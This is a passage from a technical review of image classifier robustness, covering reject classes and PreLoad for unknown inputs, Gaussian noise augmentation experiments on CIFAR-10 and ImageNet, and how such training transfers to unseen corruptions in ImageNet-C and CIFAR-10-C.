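In practice the difference was small on average. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same schedule, with ordinary photographs rather than noise as the unknown images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the average false positive rate over five combinations of training data was 19.5% for the uniform target and 19.3% or 19.6% for the reject class, depending on the score, against 60.8% for ordinary training. Differences on individual test sets were larger but offset each other. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the reject output accepted 11.6% of house-number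 photographs and the uniform target 47.4%. On photographs from CIFAR-10, which resemble the known ones, the reject output accepted 93.9%, close to the 95% expected by chance, and the uniform target 84.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a reject class with the highest real-class output as the safest choice when the unknown inputs are unpredictable, because this score also uses what the classifier has learned about the real classes.

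This analysis doesn't refute the argument of Vernekar and colleagues. Ideal outputs describe regions where training supplies enough examples to determine the network's output, while the ReLU argument concerns regions where it supplies none. The tractor suggests that an unknown photograph is closer to the second case when the training images were images of static.

### An extra logit built to grow

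Rashid and colleagues removed the element of luck from the reject class by changing the form of its logit. Their method is called PreLoad, for "Producing Larger Logits away from Data". Let $G(x)$ be the embedding, the list of features that the network computes just before its last layer. The logits of the real classes are linear in these features as usual, but the extra one uses their squares:

$$z_k = w_k\cdot G(x) + b_k, \qquad z_{K+1} = w_{K+1}\cdot G(x)^2 + b_{K+1}$$

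All entries of $w_{K+1}$ must be positive. As the features grow, a squared term with a positive coefficient eventually exceeds any linear function. Suppose there is a single feature $g$, a real class with logit $3g$, and an extra class with logit $0.1g^2 - 5$. At $g = 2$, the real class has the higher logit, 6 compared with −4.6. The extra class overtakes it at about $g = 31.6$, and at $g = 100$ its logit is 995 compared with 300 for the real class.

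Rashid and colleagues prove that with this construction no real class can approach a probability of 1 as an input moves away without limit. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually gets the highest probability in almost every direction. This second proof requires the features to grow without bound, so it doesn't apply in a direction where every feature falls to zero and only the constants $b$ remain. Neither theorem gives the distance at which the extra class overtakes the real ones. That distance depends on the learned weights, just as the overtaking point of 31.6 depended on the 0.1, and it may lie far beyond any valid image. For ordinary images, PreLoad depends on its training examples like any other reject class, and Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images, not noise.

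They tested distant inputs by multiplying uniform noise by 10,000. They tested more ordinary inputs with six datasets per network, four of other images and two of noise with valid pixel values. The table gives false positive rates (%) at 95% acceptance, averaged over five runs.

| Known images | Distant: uniform target | Distant: plain reject class | Distant: PreLoad | Ordinary: uniform target | Ordinary: plain reject class | Ordinary: PreLoad |
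|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

The results for distant inputs agree with the theory in some detail. The uniform target nearly always fails, as Vernekar and colleagues argued it would. The plain reject class succeeds or fails by chance. Its 20.0% for CIFAR-10 has an error bar of 20.0, exactly what four perfect runs and one total failure would produce, and its 80.0% for SVHN fits one perfect run and four failures. Presumably the reject logit had the steepest slope in some runs and a real class did in the others. Direction also mattered, since the plain reject class trained on MNIST went from 0.0% to 99.9% when Rashid and colleagues moved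 uniform noise 10,000 units in a random direction instead of scaling it. PreLoad stayed at zero throughout.

On ordinary images, PreLoad's guarantee made little difference. Its rates are close to those of the plain reject class, somewhat worse on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-100. Another method, which models the density of the features, also accepted no distant inputs but accepted 38.0% of the ordinary unknown images for CIFAR-10. Good behaviour at infinity is evidently a poor predictor of performance on realistic unknown inputs.

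On CIFAR-100, both reject classes did much better than the uniform target (26% and 27% against 60%), whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues found the two approaches nearly equal. The two studies used different networks, different unknown images for training and different test collections, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement. Bitterwolf and colleagues took more care to train all methods identically, so their comparison is the better guide to the objectives themselves.

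Rashid and colleagues also examined corrupted photographs of known classes, where a reject class might do harm. They measured calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. As CIFAR-10 photographs became more corrupted, calibration worsened most under ordinary training, less with the plain reject class, and least with the uniform target. The reject class probably did worse than the uniform target because corrupted photographs resemble the images it was trained on, so it takes probability away from correct answers. Rashid and colleagues credit this explanation to earlier work by Kristiadi and colleagues. A version of PreLoad that they added to an already trained network came closer to the uniform target's calibration.

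## Experiments on clean and noisy test error after noise augmentation

In theory, noise augmentation should move the decision boundary away from the training photographs, but experiments are needed to measure how far it moves in real networks and how much the error on clean pictures increases. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained networks from scratch on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested each network on the kind of noise it had trained on, which is the easiest test for noise augmentation.

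### Errors at each noise strength

For CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network (Wide-ResNet-28-10) for each σ, over 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Converted from accuracies to errors, their results are:

| σ | Noisy training error (%) | Noisy test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00625 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.0125 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.025 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.075 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
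| 0.15 | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 37.8 |

Each row gives the error of a different network on a different test, so the rising test error shows that strong noise makes the task hard even for a network trained on it, not that strong training noise is harmful. At σ = 0.25 the network still labels 62.2% of the photographs correctly, against 10% by chance. This noise level is close to the σ = 0.29 at which Zada and colleagues judged a picture to be practically pure noise, so a noise class trained on such pictures would compete with the correct classes for many pictures that a network can still recognise.

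On ImageNet they used Inception v3, another convolutional network, and measured clean errors as well.

| σ | Clean training error (%) | Clean test error (%) | Noisy training error (%) | Noisy test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 8.5 | 24.1 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 24.5 | 11.0 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 10.1 | 24.8 | 14.3 | 29.1 |
| 0.4 | 12.3 | 25.8 | 21.7 | 34.8 |
| 0.6 | 13.9 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 40.3 |
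| 0.8 | 15.4 | 27.6 | 34.8 | 46.0 |

The clean test error rises at every step, but only by 3.5 points in all.

Ford and colleagues drew σ at random up to a maximum in training, so the σ in each row is presumably that maximum. Their results on ImageNet-C suggest that the noisy ImageNet tests did not use a constant σ of the stated size either. ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The network trained with σ up to 0.4 got 43% wrong on the strongest Gaussian noise, which has a σ of 0.38, whereas the table gives 34.8% for 0.4. The table may average over strengths from 0 to the maximum, or it may measure σ on a wider pixel scale. Either way, the ImageNet errors probably understate what a constant σ of the stated size would produce.

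ImageNet-C also provides the error of an ordinary network on the same noise, which the table lacks. Averaged over the five strengths of Gaussian noise, the ordinary network got 59.7% wrong and the network trained with σ up to 0.4 got 32.5% wrong. Noise augmentation therefore reduced error by 27.2 points on noisy pictures and increased it by 1.7 points on clean ones. With these differences, it lowers the overall error if more than about 6% of the pictures in use are noisy in this way.

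These figures come from noise that Ford and colleagues added in memory, just before classification. The downloadable version of ImageNet-C stores the noisy pictures as JPEG files, and on those the benefit nearly disappears, with error rates of 63.4% for the ordinary network and 59.7% for the noise-trained one. The break-even share of noisy pictures rises from 6% to about 31%. On the strongest noise, JPEG compression alone raised the noise-trained network's error from 43% to 90%, though a person can hardly see the difference. So even on Gaussian noise, the improvement can depend on the noise reaching the network in the same form as during training.

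### Why fitting the noisy training photographs is not enough

At σ = 0.15, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 0.1% of noisy training photographs but 22.5% of noisy test photographs. Adding fresh noise at every pass prevents the network from memorising particular noise patterns, but it can still memorise the underlying photographs.

A rough calculation shows that a classifier could reach near-zero training error on noisy images by memorising the training photographs. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated photographs are typically about $0.25\sqrt{2}\sqrt{3072} \approx 20$ apart. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15 along the line between them, so it would have to be about 65 standard deviations out to bring a noisy copy closer to the wrong photograph. A program that stored all 50,000 training photographs and returned the label of the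 nearest one would therefore make almost no errors on noisy copies of them, but it would have no reliable way to classify a new photograph, noisy or clean. So we can infer little about noisy test error from a noisy training error near zero.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the gap between noisy training and noisy test error shrinks from 15.1 points at σ = 0.1 to 11.2 at σ = 0.8. The ordinary network has a gap of 15.6 points on clean pictures. The noisy training error grows by 23.8 points, more than the noisy test error does, so Inception v3 evidently could not fit a million strongly noisy photographs. A larger network or longer training might help, whereas the CIFAR-10 network had already fitted its training set and would more plausibly benefit from additional photographs.

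Noisy test errors are spread across many images rather than concentrated in a few. Ford and colleagues estimated an error rate for each CIFAR-10 test image over many draws of noise. With a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. Many images that the network usually classifies correctly are misclassified under some draws of noise.

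### Error in noise and the distance to the nearest error

Those rare failures reveal how close a photograph lies to the boundary. For a flat boundary at distance $m$, noise causes an error with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$. Ford and colleagues use this relation in reverse. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a photograph are errors, the nearest error lies at distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

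where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR photograph lies 5.54 from its original, 24 times as far. A classifier can therefore handle 99% of random changes of length 5.54 and still fail on a well-chosen change of length 0.23.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula also holds for them. For each test photograph, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified picture by repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raised the loss. This search may miss a closer one, so it gives only an upper limit on the distance. For ordinary and noise-trained networks on both datasets, most photographs fell close to the line the formula predicts.

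The formula relating the tolerated σ to the distance to the nearest error does not hold exactly. Noise augmentation increased both but had more effect on the tolerated σ, while training on pictures optimised to fool the network had more effect on the distance. Individual photographs can also deviate greatly from the formula. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance calculated for "poodle".

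MNIST also provides a clear exception. A network trained on images optimised to fool it resisted small changes better than an ordinary network, but misclassified 21.8% of digits under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that the network violated the flat-boundary assumption. Earlier work had observed that it seemed to learn a threshold on pixel values, which removes small changes but not large ones.

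The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary, but for distances from the noisy copies rather than from the clean photograph. If a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The median distance to an error therefore cannot exceed this limit for any network, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured came close to it.

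By the same formula, the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate under noise falls. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate on a photograph from 10% to 1% increases the distance from 0.13 to 0.23, and cutting it further to 0.1% increases the distance only to 0.31. A distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of about three in ten million. Noise augmentation that leaves an error rate of several per cent on a photograph therefore leaves errors close to it, at least where the boundary is nearly flat.

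### How many of the training images need noise

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for 100 epochs. They varied the strength of the noise (σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5) and the share of training photographs that received it (from 0% to 100% in nine steps), with ten runs for each setting. In a preliminary run without noise, the network had a clean test error of 7.11%.

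On clean test images, the accuracy of networks trained at σ = 0.1 stayed fairly stable regardless of how many training images were noisy. At σ = 0.3 and 0.5, accuracy fell as the share of noisy images increased. When every test image had noise of the same strength as in training, adding noise to 5% of the training images (2,250) produced most of the fall in loss, and the curves flattened beyond about 10%. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues plot the Gaussian results without stating numbers, but they give some for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. When this noise affected 20% of the pixels, a network trained without noise misclassified about 75% of the test images, compared with about 9% for networks trained with noise in 10 to 20% of the images.

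Loss can exaggerate such an improvement. If the probability of the correct class rises from 0.001% to 10%, the loss on that picture falls from 11.5 to 2.3, although the answer may still be wrong. But accuracy also improved substantially at 5%, so the gain was more than a reduction in misplaced confidence. Harder test pictures alone could explain the poorer noisy results at σ = 0.5, because those networks were also tested on pictures with noise of σ = 0.5. This makes the paper's suggestion that the results may be a sign of too much regularisation less convincing.

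A second experiment shows both the drawback and the benefit of training with noise. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) alternate epochs of clean training with epochs in which every photograph receives noise. Because noise can make the weight updates erratically large, they shrink the updates in noisy epochs, usually to 0.4 times the size of those in the preceding clean epoch. They trained a Wide-ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 and varied how many of the 100 epochs were noisy. The paper reports average errors over 15 corruptions and over the 12 that are not noise. From these, one can calculate the average over the other three: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, and shot noise, which imitates the graininess of photographs taken in dim light.

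| Epochs with Gaussian noise, out of 100 | Clean test error (%) | Error on the three kinds of noise (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 75 |
| 1 | 25.6 | 74 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 71 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 71 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 65 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 60 |
| 33 | 26.0 | 53 |
| 50 | 28.3 | 46 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 46 |

Adding noise in up to about a fifth of the epochs does not raise error on clean pictures and may lower it slightly. Increasing the share from a fifth to a half raises clean error by 3.3 points and lowers error on noisy pictures by about 15 points. Dropping the remaining clean epochs raises clean error by another 15 points without lowering noisy error.

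Using noisy images in five of 100 epochs lowered the noisy error only from 75% to 71%, which seems to conflict with the German result that 5% is nearly enough. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested with exactly the noise used in training and mixed noisy photographs with clean ones throughout. Wiemann and colleagues tested several strengths and two further kinds of noise, weakened the noisy updates, and trained for long stretches on clean images alone, during which the network could forget what it had learned from the noisy ones. A share of 5% is probably enough only when the test noise closely matches the training noise.

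### Vision transformers

The networks so far are all convolutional. Wiemann and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They took a transformer, ViT-B/16, and a convolutional network, ResNet50, that already classified ImageNet, and continued training them (fine-tuning) with noisy images in about one epoch in five. They also combined noise with four other training methods, including SAM and AugMix, which appear in the table below. SAM looks for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly, and AugMix blends several altered versions of each photograph. The noisy test uses the Gaussian noise of ImageNet-C, with results averaged over its five strengths.

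| Network and method | Clean test error, without → with noise (%) | Gaussian noise test error, without → with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, plain fine-tuning | 20.1 → 19.5 | 80.2 → 75.2 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 17.5 → 17.4 | 72.2 → 69.5 |
| ViT-B/16, AugMix | 17.8 → 17.5 | 71.1 → 66.5 |
| ResNet50, plain fine-tuning | 25.8 → 25.5 | 93.5 → 92.7 |

The transformer's error on noisy images fell by about 3 to 5 points, and its clean error did not rise. The clean improvements are only 0.1 to 0.6 points, and the clean errors have standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points, so chance may explain some of the improvements. The noisy errors are suspiciously high. Ford and colleagues measured a noisy error of 63.4% on the JPEG files of ImageNet-C for an ordinary Inception v3, whose clean error was close to that of this ResNet50. The test procedures probably differed, so the changes within each row are more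 trustworthy than the absolute error rates.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned the same type of transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with noise at ImageNet-C severity level 1, 2 or 4 (σ of 0.08, 0.12 or 0.26). On 1,000 new noisy photographs, accuracy rose with the strength of the training noise, while accuracy on clean photographs barely changed. If the clean test set was equally small, a loss of one percentage point, about what Ford and colleagues measured on ImageNet, could easily have gone undetected. Gao and colleagues also applied the network's final classification step to its intermediate layers. After fine-tuning on noise, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer than before, although the effect was weaker than after fine-tuning on blur.

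*FastDINOv2* (2025) reports a slight drop in clean accuracy for a transformer trained with patches of Gaussian noise. The training also used downsampled images for three quarters of the epochs, so the noise may not have caused the drop.

### Strength, range and starting point

Stronger training noise generally lowers noisy error and raises clean error. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) found this when it varied σ, and proposed adding noise to only a patch of each picture. According to Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, this method preserves clean accuracy and sometimes improves it. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) found that clean error also rose with both noise augmentation and a penalty designed to replace it. It notes that a method can lower noisy error by letting clean error rise, so only networks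 with similar clean errors can be compared fairly. Among such networks on MNIST, its penalty matched or beat augmentation with 21 noisy copies of each picture.

A network trained at a single σ may still work at other noise levels. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet at different fixed values of σ and found that 0.5 worked best overall, although the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a σ of only 0.38. They also tried drawing σ from 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, the strengths used in ImageNet-C. The success of 0.5 suggests that this network did not overfit badly to one noise level, although the overall score also includes other corruptions.

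A noise range that starts at zero probably has another advantage, because it includes nearly clean images. Ford and colleagues added noise to every ImageNet image, with σ up to 0.4, and lost only 1.7 points on clean images. The Wide-ResNet that Wiemann and colleagues trained only on noisy epochs lost 17.7 points. The datasets and noise settings differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the range, but both results are consistent with a network needing some clean or nearly clean images throughout training.

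The order of training seems to matter for the same reason. Wiemann and colleagues compared seven schedules, using salt-and-pepper noise on 65% of pixel values. Alternating clean and noisy phases gave the best final accuracy on both clean and noisy pictures. Networks trained on schedules that switched only once either lost their tolerance of noise or did poorly on clean pictures. This suggests that fine-tuning on noisy pictures alone is risky, yet Gao and colleagues did that without noticeable harm. They used few photographs, a small learning rate and at most ten epochs, which may have limited forgetting. None of these studies trained the same network both from scratch and by fine-tuning with the same noise, so they don't show how much the starting point matters.

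## Experiments on transfer to unseen corruptions

Training a network on Gaussian noise reduces its errors on Gaussian noise, but rain on a lens or bad compression degrades images in other ways, and no training set can include every possible corruption. The practical case for noise augmentation therefore depends largely on transfer, meaning whether training on noise also reduces errors on corruptions absent from training, such as blur, fog or pixelation. Published results range from no transfer to surprisingly good transfer, partly because researchers averaged different things.

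### The two benchmarks

Most of the experiments use ImageNet-C or its small-image counterpart CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Both apply the same 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to the ordinary test photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse (salt-and-pepper) |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom |
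| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Software generates all 15 test corruptions, including snow. Researchers can tune on four other corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) instead of the test set.

The simplest score is the average error over all corruptions and strengths. Many papers instead report the mean corruption error, which divides each error by that of AlexNet, an older network, to allow for some corruptions being harder than others. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error on corruption $c$ at strength $s$,

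$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

An ordinary ResNet50, for example, misclassifies 70.7% of the pictures with Gaussian noise and AlexNet misclassifies 88.6%, so the ratio for this corruption is 80%. For brightness, the errors are 32.0% and 56.5%, so the ratio is 57%. A relative version of the score subtracts each network's clean test error before taking the ratio. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, warn that a classifier that gives the same answer for every picture gets a perfect relative score of zero.

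### Three corruptions out of fifteen

All these scores include the noise group, so for a network trained on Gaussian noise they combine transfer to unseen corruptions with performance on the training corruption. An experiment by Rusak and colleagues shows how much this matters. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 with noise in half of each batch, either at a fixed σ of 0.5 or at a σ drawn from the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses. The table gives their results as errors, with the group figures calculated from their results for single corruptions.

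| ImageNet-C error (%) | Ordinary training | Noise at σ = 0.5 | Noise at the five test strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73 | 42 | 35 |
| Blur | 65 | 58 | 62 |
| Weather | 54 | 52 | 53 |
| Digital | 54 | 49 | 50 |
| All 15 corruptions | 60.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| The 12 without noise | 57.7 | 52.9 | 54.8 |

Training at σ = 0.5 lowers the average error over all 15 corruptions by 10.2 points, but about six of those points come from the three noise corruptions. Over the other twelve, the error falls by 4.8 points, so the training does transfer to them, but the gain is less than half the overall average. Similarly, the mean corruption error falls by 13 points over all 15 corruptions but by only about 6.5 over the twelve.

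The two noise-trained networks have almost the same overall average, but when the noise group is excluded, the one trained at σ = 0.5 gained 4.8 points and the other only 2.9. The second network does better on noise because it trained on exactly the strengths used in the test, and this hides its weaker transfer to other corruptions. The overall average therefore doesn't show which training method is better for foggy or blurred pictures.

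Kireev and colleagues point out that leaving out only Gaussian noise doesn't solve the problem, because training on it also helps with the other kinds of noise. In the experiment above, the error fell by 32 points on shot noise and 33 points on impulse noise, slightly more than the 29 points on Gaussian noise.

On CIFAR-10-C, training with Gaussian noise can lower the average error while raising the error on corruptions other than noise. Ford and colleagues used a version of this benchmark that contains speckle, shot and impulse noise but no Gaussian noise. Training with σ up to 0.1 lowered their network's average error from 23.7% to 18.8%, but raised its error on the twelve non-noise corruptions from 19.3% to 20.6%. With σ up to 0.4, the error on those twelve rose to 27.8%.

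### The reports of failure

The best-known negative result comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018), which tested people and networks on 12 kinds of image corruption. The networks' performance dropped much faster than people's as the corruption grew stronger. Training networks on one corruption tended not to help with the others. According to Rusak and colleagues, training on one kind of noise did not even help with other kinds.

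The later experiments contradict the part about noise. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise cut the error on impulse noise from 62.0% to 33.6% when they applied the corruption in memory, and the ResNet50 above made similar gains. Rusak and colleagues suggest that transfer failed in the earlier work because Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise. That is plausible, since very strong noise can leave little of the object to learn from. But Rusak and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with weaker noise, so the explanation is untested.

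Rusak and colleagues also count Lopes and colleagues, who proposed adding noise only to a patch of each picture, among the sceptics. The patch-trained ResNet50 of Lopes and colleagues has an error of 56.3% on the twelve non-noise corruptions, against 57.7% for the ordinary ResNet50 that Rusak and colleagues used. It is hard to conclude anything from this 1.4-point difference, because the two networks come from different laboratories and a comparison is only informative if both come from the same training code. Two ordinarily trained copies of Inception v3, one from Ford and colleagues and one from Rusak and colleagues, differ by 2.6 points on the same twelve corruptions and by 19 points on pixelation.

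The Inception v3 results allow such a comparison for both groups. Rusak and colleagues describe the improvement found by Ford and colleagues as low, and they repeated the experiment with their own recipe on the same architecture. Subtracting each group's own ordinary network gives the number of points by which noise augmentation lowered the error on the stored files of ImageNet-C:

| Reduction in error (points) | Ford and colleagues: from scratch, σ up to 0.4 | Rusak and colleagues: fine-tuned, σ = 0.4 |
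|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.7 | 19.7 |
| Blur | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| Weather | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Digital | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| The 12 without noise | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The two recipes differ by less than a point on the twelve corruptions that measure transfer. Nearly all of the newer recipe's apparent advantage comes from the noise group. Ford and colleagues reported a "weak effect" and Rusak and colleagues a "surprisingly good" one, but the overall amount of transfer was about the same. Fine-tuning on a fixed σ helped more with blur, while training from scratch on a range of σ helped more with weather and digital corruptions.

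Ford and colleagues gained only 3.7 points on noise because the stored files were JPEG-compressed, but Rusak and colleagues still gained almost 20 points on the same files. A network trained on noise therefore doesn't have to be this sensitive to compression, though it is unclear which part of Rusak and colleagues' training method prevents it.

### Clean images in the batch

Kireev and colleagues provide the clearest test of how the share of noisy images affects transfer. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, adding noise either to every image or to half of each batch. For each scheme they chose the best σ from five candidates, which was 0.05 with all images noisy and 0.1 with half. The group errors are again calculated from the results for single corruptions.

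| CIFAR-10-C error (%) | Ordinary training | All images noisy | Half the images noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 47.1 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Blur | 25.2 | 24.3 | 16.7 |
| Weather | 13.7 | 16.1 | 14.3 |
| Digital | 20.8 | 21.4 | 17.5 |
| All 15 corruptions | 25.4 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| The 12 without noise | 19.9 | 20.6 | 16.1 |
| No corruption (clean) | 4.9 | 7.5 | 6.8 |

When every training image is noisy, the overall error falls by 5.9 points, but the error on the twelve unseen corruptions rises slightly. When half the images are clean, the error on those twelve falls by 3.8 points, close to the gain on ImageNet-C. The often-cited finding by Kireev and colleagues that noise harms performance on weather and digital corruptions holds only when every training image is noisy. With half the images clean, performance improves on digital corruptions and worsens by about half a point on weather corruptions.

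They blame what they call σ-overfitting, in which a network adapts to the one noise strength it trained on. To show this, they measured the average loss on 1,000 test images with noise from σ = 0 to 0.1. For the network trained only on images with σ = 0.05, the loss was lowest just below 0.05. It rose with stronger noise, as one would expect, but also towards clean images, which should have been easier. The network had trained only on noisy copies in a thin shell around each clean image, and on nothing inside that shell. Including clean images in each training batch removed the effect on CIFAR-10.

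The results for blur fit this explanation. A blurred picture is even smoother than a clean one, so a network trained only on grainy pictures is badly prepared for it. When all training images were noisy, the error rose from 16.2% to 21.2% on defocus blur and from 20.9% to 28.0% on motion blur. When half were clean, the errors fell to 13.5% and 17.8%, below those of the ordinary network.

On ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class of ImageNet, including clean images in training reduced σ-overfitting but did not eliminate it. The network trained with half its images noisy had a loss about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45, even though the weaker noise leaves more of the picture visible. The full-size ResNet50 of Rusak and colleagues may have had a milder form of the same problem. After training at σ = 0.5, it misclassified about 42% of images with Gaussian noise at σ from 0.08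 to 0.38, whereas the network trained at those strengths misclassified about 33%.

Kireev and colleagues also tried penalising the slope of the loss directly, which should have the same effect as training with very weak noise. The error over the twelve corruptions was 19.5% with this penalty, 19.9% with ordinary training and 16.1% with noise added to half the images. Transfer evidently requires noise too strong for the weak-noise theory to describe.

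### Other explanations for the disagreement

Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 from scratch for 120 epochs and got worse results than with fine-tuning, but they don't say by how much. Fine-tuning can't be essential, because training from scratch gave Ford and colleagues 4.0 points of transfer on ImageNet-C and Kireev and colleagues 3.8 on CIFAR-10-C. Starting from a good network may still save effort or add a point or so.

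The best value of σ depends on the dataset. Rusak and colleagues found that σ = 0.5 worked best on both ImageNet-C and MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits. Noise with σ up to 0.4 helped Ford and colleagues on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the same range raised the error on corruptions other than noise by 8.5 points. Image size probably explains part of this difference, since noise is easier to average out in a large photograph.

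No choice of σ seems to make up for a lack of clean images. Kireev and colleagues added noise to every ImageNet-100 training image and tried ten values of σ. The best was the smallest, 0.001. Noise that weak is invisible, yet the average error on corrupted images was 53.3%, slightly above the 52.5% of ordinary training. With noise in only half the images, the error was 44.8%. These averages include noise corruptions, so not all of the improvement from including clean images is transfer to unseen corruptions.

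Ford and colleagues drew σ at random from zero upwards, which is a compromise between the two schemes. This produced transfer on ImageNet-C but not on CIFAR-10-C. The share of clean images is therefore the best supported of the proposed explanations, followed by a σ suited to the dataset.

Tuning on the test corruptions gives noise augmentation an advantage in all these comparisons. Rusak and colleagues picked σ by the score on ImageNet-C itself, and Kireev and colleagues tuned on the same 15 corruptions that they report. The noise level was therefore chosen partly for accuracy on corruptions such as blur and fog, even though the networks did not train on them. The advantage is probably small, because only one number was tuned. Kireev and colleagues checked this for a related method, training on images optimised to fool the network, by tuning on the four spare corruptions instead. In five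 of six cases they arrived at the same setting, and in the sixth the test accuracy did not change. They did not report the same check for Gaussian noise.

### Fog and contrast

Training with noise fails to help on fog and reduced contrast in almost every experiment. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that the error on fog rose from 11.5% with ordinary training to 28.5% when all training images were noisy and 21.3% when half were. For reduced contrast, the errors were 23.6%, 41.6% and 33.7%. The average error over the other ten corruptions fell from 20.4% to 17.7% and 13.9%, respectively, which shows clear transfer under both schemes.

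The damage grows with the strength of the corruption. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, training with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.1 raised the error on the mildest contrast reduction in CIFAR-10-C from 5.3% to 9.5%. On the strongest, the error rose from 14.3% to 80.6%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Noise augmentation also harms performance on fog and contrast for ImageNet, but the JPEG compression of the ImageNet-C files hides much of the harm. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, noise augmentation raised the average error from 54.8% to 61.0% on contrast and from 40.0% to 46.0% on fog. On the compressed files, the same network did practically as well as the ordinary one on both corruptions. The ResNet50 of Rusak and colleagues likewise lost only about two points on fog and none on contrast on ImageNet-C. The CIFAR-10-C files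 are not JPEG-compressed, which explains part of the apparent difference between the two datasets.

Yin and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), linked the success of different training methods to the spatial frequencies that each corruption affects. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). In a typical photograph, the power at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $A/f^2$, where $A$ depends on the picture. Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it has the same power at every frequency, proportional to $\sigma^2$. With suitable units, the noise drowns out the photograph above the frequency

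$$f^* = \frac{\sqrt{A}}{\sigma}$$

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers this limit to a fifth of its value. A network trained on strong noise must therefore classify by coarse structure, so it should do better on corruptions that damage fine detail. The results for single corruptions on ImageNet-C agree well with this prediction. Outside the noise group, the ResNet50 trained at σ = 0.5 gained most on glass blur (11 points), pixelation (10), JPEG compression (9) and defocus blur (8), all of which mainly affect fine detail.

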